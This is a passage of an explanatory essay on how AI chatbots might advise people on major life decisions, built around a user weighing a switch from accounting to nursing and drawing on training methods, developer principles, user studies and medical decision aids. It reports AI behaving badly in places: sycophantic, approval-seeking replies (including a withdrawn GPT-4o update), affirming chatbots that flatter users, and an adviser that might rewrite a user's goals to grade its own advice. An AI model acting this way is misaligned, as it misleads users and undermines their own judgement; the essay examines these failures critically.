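The role of coach matters most over many conversations. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply the first time. After weeks of such replies, the user may have put off looking honestly at the relationship, even though each reply was reasonable on its own. A coach would point out the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different kind of help.

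The training signals in the proposal that are easiest to collect need no follow-up. Developers would score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate ambiguity, inviting them to see another person's side, and keeping sympathy separate from agreement. Researchers would first have to show that these surrogate features predict later outcomes. Developers could also send volunteers questionnaires days or weeks later, asking about their life satisfaction and about the decision. At first they would use the answers only to evaluate the system, and they would train on them only after checking that the answers measure the right thing.

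If a real result does arrive, a technique called potential-based shaping can spread it over a long conversation. After each turn, the system receives a bonus:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) is a prediction, made at point s, of how well things will turn out, and it drops to 0 once the real result is in. If γ is 1, each bonus is the change in that prediction. Say the prediction for Ana starts at 0.4 and a glowing reply raises it to 0.9. The bonuses are then +0.5 and, when the result arrives, −0.9, which add up to −0.4. In a plainer conversation, the prediction goes from 0.4 to 0.3 and then 0.5, and the bonuses of −0.1, +0.2 and −0.5 also add up to −0.4. The bonuses give earlier feedback, but only the real result can make one conversation score higher than the other overall. Anderson and colleagues note that shaping doesn't determine which result to aim for.

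Denton and colleagues would include results for people's thinking skills, relationships, emotional health, and sense of identity and agency. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the specialists more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. Similarly, a chatbot that settles each of Ana's doubts might bring her relief every evening while she slowly stops trusting her own judgement. Denton and colleagues want developers to find out where immediate preferences conflict with long-term welfare and then balance the two, rather than replace those preferences with one fixed idea of welfare.

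The way developers combine the aims can change which reply ranks first. Suppose one reply scores 9 for satisfaction and 4 for honesty, and another scores 7 for both. With equal weights, the second reply ranks first, with 7 to the other's 6.5. If satisfaction gets 70% of the weight, the first reply leads by 7.5 to 7. A rule that no reply may score below 6 for honesty would exclude the first reply whatever the weights. Anderson and colleagues favour such limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

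Psychologists have questionnaires for many of these results, including some for dependence on chatbots. Because people tire of questionnaires, some researchers have tried to estimate the scores from what users write. Mitchell and colleagues support this work but warn that, without proper validation, the methods give only weak approximations that may not hold in other settings. For instance, Ana's messages might become more cheerful because she had stopped mentioning her doubts to a chatbot that always argued with them.

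The case for a wellbeing mode still rests mostly on the faults of current systems. The UK trial found no lasting gain from advice over talk about hobbies, which shows that there is a problem but not that this mode would solve it. Some critics would change only the instructions and the interface, not the training, which is faster and easier to reverse. Anderson and colleagues reply that training a model for approval will keep working against such instructions. That is plausible, but nobody has compared the two approaches over a period long enough to matter for a career.

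### What developers' written principles ask for

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The five core values in the revised version are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

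*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), includes a passage in which OpenAI writes that a model that optimises for immediate approval fails people where they most need its abilities. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, it can mention that they might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. If a model predicted that Ana would choose nursing after more thought, it could tell her why, but it should not write to her as if she had already chosen it.

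In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. For example, it can simply write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, but if a user has said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. Anthropic also regards paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

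The two companies therefore ask for much the same thing in Ana's case, although Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. Both rely on what the user would think on reflection. This standard works well for an angry email, which most people would judge the same way the next morning. It is less helpful when Ana would endorse nursing if she became a nurse and accounting if she stayed an accountant. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about hard cases.

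Written principles also don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI's earlier guidance already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) gives more specific draft guidance. The model should be "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It should ask questions when it lacks context, but give a recommendation if the user wants one and it knows enough. It should look for options between the two that the user has named, and say so when it raises something they did not ask about. In high-stakes cases, it should also ask whether the user is deciding too quickly or without the right people.

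In one of the note's sample conversations, a product manager feels an "itch" to leave a bank. The model suggests some options and asks what is behind the itch. When the user says they want more meaningful work, the model asks whether they mean helping people they care about, working on an important problem, seeing the direct results of their decisions, or building something new. In the scenarios the author tried, current chatbots often gave a detailed analysis before they had enough information to make it useful. The author spent only a couple of days on the problem and calls the conclusions very tentative.

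### Leaving the judgement to the user

The researchers behind *LLMs as Oracles* worry about people who treat a chatbot as an all-knowing authority on their own lives. They sort personal questions by whether the user hands over the judgement or asks for help in making it. Ana could ask about the same things in either way:

| What Ana wants to do | Handing over the judgement | Asking for help with it |
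|---|---|---|
| Understand herself | "Why do I keep putting this off?" | "What are common reasons for putting off a career change?" |
| Judge what is right | "Is it selfish to retrain?" | "How might different people in my family see it?" |
| Choose | "Should I apply?" | "What are some ways to test whether nursing suits me?" |
| Express herself | "Write to my manager and ask for shorter hours." | "Here is my draft. Can you make it clearer?" |

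To see whether the first kind of question is becoming more common, the researchers analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. When the same person asked a personal question, the odds that they would hand over the judgement rose by about 40% a year. Someone who did so in half of their personal questions one year would do so in about 58% the next. The 52 people also sent roughly twice as many messages each year. But questions that handed over the judgement did not become a larger share of all messages, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing, and the older WildChat collection showed no overall increase either. All 52 regularly used AI for personal matters, so the trend may be weaker among other people.

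Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent way of using AI. After seeing an analysis of their messages, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 planned to leave fewer judgements to it. One said they ask AI to decide when they are under stress but prefer to work things out themselves once life is back to normal. When asked how a chatbot should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted equal amounts of direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help with their thinking, and 6 leaned towards direction. An adviser that always refused to give an opinion would therefore disappoint many of them.

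The chatbot's behaviour has some influence on how often people hand over the judgement. In the researchers' reanalysis of the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people did so in 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot and 5.5% of messages to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% for the neutral one. The gap did not grow over the three weeks.

The researchers propose two ways to make a chatbot's replies less like an oracle's. The first is to tell the model whether the user wants to work the matter out alone, get a fast answer or learn something lasting. The model can also choose among these goals itself before it replies. A general instruction to think about users' long-term goals was not enough. The second way is to train the model further on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply leaves more of the judgement to the user. Another model wrote the preferred replies for a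 training set of 6,821 examples. The researchers did not observe what users did afterwards, so it is unclear whether fewer recommendations would lead to better decisions or only slower ones.

A recommendation can also help someone think. According to earlier research cited in the paper, people's feelings about how a coin lands can reveal what they already wanted. Similarly, an adviser could give Ana a tentative recommendation and ask whether she was relieved or disappointed to read it.

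### Decision aids in medicine

Doctors have much more experience helping people choose by their own values. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the options for a treatment or test, gives the chances of benefit and harm, and helps patients work out which benefits and harms matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) compared these aids with usual care, using 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The review was done for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies.

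| Result | Difference with a decision aid |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | About 12 points higher out of 100 |
| Accurate idea of the chances | 1.94 times as likely |
| Choice that fits the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely |
| Regret | About 1 point lower out of 100, which may be chance |

The third result is the most useful for AI advisers, because a developer can measure it without waiting for the outcome. If Ana says free evenings matter most to her and then picks a job with constant night shifts, the mismatch is visible straight away. Somebody still has to decide which choices fit which values, and the test doesn't predict whether her values will change. But as long as the chatbot gives her accurate facts, the test doesn't reward it for raising her hopes.

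Many studies measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) introduced in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*. It asks how far people agree with five statements: that the decision was right, that they regret it, that they would make the same choice again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. Answers run from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). After reversing the answers about regret and harm, so that a higher number always means more regret, researchers calculate

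score = 25 × (average answer − 1)

which gives a result from 0 to 100. Suppose Ana agrees at 44 that retraining was right and wise and that she would do it again (2 each), is neutral about regretting it (3), and agrees that it did her a lot of harm (2, which becomes 4). Her average is 2.6 and her score is 40. Someone who was neutral about most of the statements could get a similar score for quite different reasons, so a developer should look at the separate answers too.

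The aids may have had little effect on regret because most patients regret little to begin with, because people come to defend whatever they chose, or because better-informed choices did not lead to better lives. A developer who judged these aids by regret alone would have seen almost no benefit, even though patients understood their options much better. This is a reason to be cautious about making lower regret a main target of training.

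Good figures are often available for each option in a medical decision but seldom in a career decision, and a chatbot can make mistakes that a carefully checked leaflet would not contain. The trials therefore support the method more than any particular chatbot that uses it.

### Small trials and check-ins

When good figures are missing, Ana can sometimes produce evidence of her own. In the earlier example, where finishing nursing school was worth 10 to her and dropping out −6, a 0.3 chance of finishing made retraining worth −1.2, less than staying. But she could first volunteer on a ward one evening a week. Suppose 80% of the people who would finish enjoy volunteering, and so do 30% of those who would drop out. If she applies only if she enjoys it, the plan is worth

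0.3 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.3 × (−6) = 2.4 − 1.26 = 1.14

The trial makes a bad bet reasonable if it costs her less than 1.14. It helps because she can change her mind after a few months of volunteering, before she has paid two years of fees. If future graduates and future drop-outs were equally likely to enjoy volunteering, she would learn nothing from it about whether she would graduate, so the trial would have no value.

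Some choices, such as having a child, can't be tried out first. A trial can also become an excuse for delay, so Ana should set a date for her decision before she starts.

She should also write down what she hopes to gain and what would make her stop. An adviser can later ask about those aims as well as whether she is happy. This protects her against an adviser that raises her satisfaction by talking her out of what she wanted. She may still change her aims, but she will notice the change if she has the original list in front of her. She should control the list, because an adviser that could rewrite it could change the standard for judging its own advice.

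### A sample answer

If Ana had already given the chatbot her salary, the fees and a nurse's likely pay, it might reply like this:

> I wouldn't apply yet, but I wouldn't give up on nursing either. I'd take three months to find out some things you can't settle by thinking about them. Retraining would cost you about $270,000 in lost pay and fees, and you'd be 64 before a nurse's higher pay made up for it, so you would need other reasons to do this, and you may well have them. I can't tell from averages whether you'd like the work. It might also change what you want from a job. For example, you could come to care less about a predictable week. Would you welcome that, or does it put you off? Are you tired of accounting, or of your firm? If it's the firm, changing employers would be much cheaper, and a hospital finance office might be worth a look. You could ask the nursing school how many of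 its students finish, talk to a few nurses, including one who left, and see whether a local hospital takes evening volunteers. Volunteering isn't nursing, so one good or bad shift won't prove much, but it would help to notice whether you want to go back. Before you start, I'd suggest writing down what you want from a change and what would make you decide against it, and keeping the list yourself. If you like, we can go through it together in three months, and again a year after you've decided. It's also worth knowing whether my first sentence disappointed or relieved you. If you'd rather just have help with the application, we can do that instead.

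Nobody has tested this reply, and Ana might well prefer a warmer one. It also isn't neutral, because it recommends waiting. An adviser impressed by Levitt's coin-toss experiment, in which undecided people were happier after making a change, might have told her to apply. Mentioning the money first may also make it seem more important than it is to her.

### Paternalism

Any adviser that looks beyond what users ask for can be paternalistic, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. Anderson and colleagues compare a good adviser to a therapist who questions a client's story and to a parent who refuses a child's requests for sweets. The therapist is the better model because Ana is an adult, not a small child whose parents may overrule her. She may spend her savings on nursing school even if her adviser thinks it unwise.

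It is harder to settle who decides what counts as wellbeing. Denton and colleagues accept that standards differ between people and cultures, and want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. A developer that rewarded high life satisfaction might steer people away from demanding work that they find worthwhile. Decision aids suggest that an adviser could partly solve this by taking the standard from the user. It could then tell Ana that a plan conflicts with something she said she wanted, without claiming to know what a good life is. This works less well when her choice affects others, such as a partner who would have to pay the bills, and it fails when her aims were shaped by having few options.

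Anderson and colleagues' main reply to the objection is that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any challenge and be free to leave. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings, labels and screen design still influence people, and they want outsiders to audit these too. Free choice also limits how much good the mode can do. More than half of the participants in one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments chose to keep the affirming chatbot, and the people most attached to flattery may be the least likely to switch on a coach. Making the mode the default would reach more of them, but many would then receive challenges they didn't ask for. Asking people takes little effort, so a reasonable compromise is to offer the choice clearly when someone first brings up a major decision, and to let them change it at any time.

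An AI adviser cannot be completely neutral about wellbeing, though some people would prefer that. A chatbot has to decide which facts to mention, in what order, and whether to ask a question or just answer. A model trained on approval also already has a standard, which is whether the user is pleased at the end of the turn. But some advisers steer much less than others. One that gives Ana the school's completion rate and asks what she wants from work leaves more of the decision to her than one that scores her future against a developer's list.

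Small biases also matter more when millions of people ask the same few systems. *LLMs as Oracles* warns that providers could gain great influence over people's values, and that decisions could become more alike. A human careers adviser with a slight preference for safe jobs affects a few hundred clients, while a popular chatbot with the same preference could affect how many people across a whole country retrain.

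### Commercial incentives

Companies have little financial reason to find out how their advice turns out. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and customer retention targets both reward continued conversation, even when the user would be better off with less. If an adviser helped Ana settle her question in two conversations and sent her to talk to nurses, its provider would lose the two years of weekly conversations she might otherwise have had. Follow-up also costs money and may produce bad news.

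The provider's incentives are mixed. Each message from a customer on a flat subscription adds to the provider's costs, so the provider gains if she stays subscribed but not if she sends more messages. Good advice may also earn trust and recommendations. But people can recommend an adviser only for what they have noticed, and Ana will not know for years whether the advice was good.

Anderson and colleagues therefore want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for, and to publish how often it agrees or disagrees with users and whether those rates change after an update. Disclosure would make it harder to sell a mode as good for people while training it to keep them talking. To check whether the mode helps, outside evaluators would also need the follow-up results, including how many users never replied.
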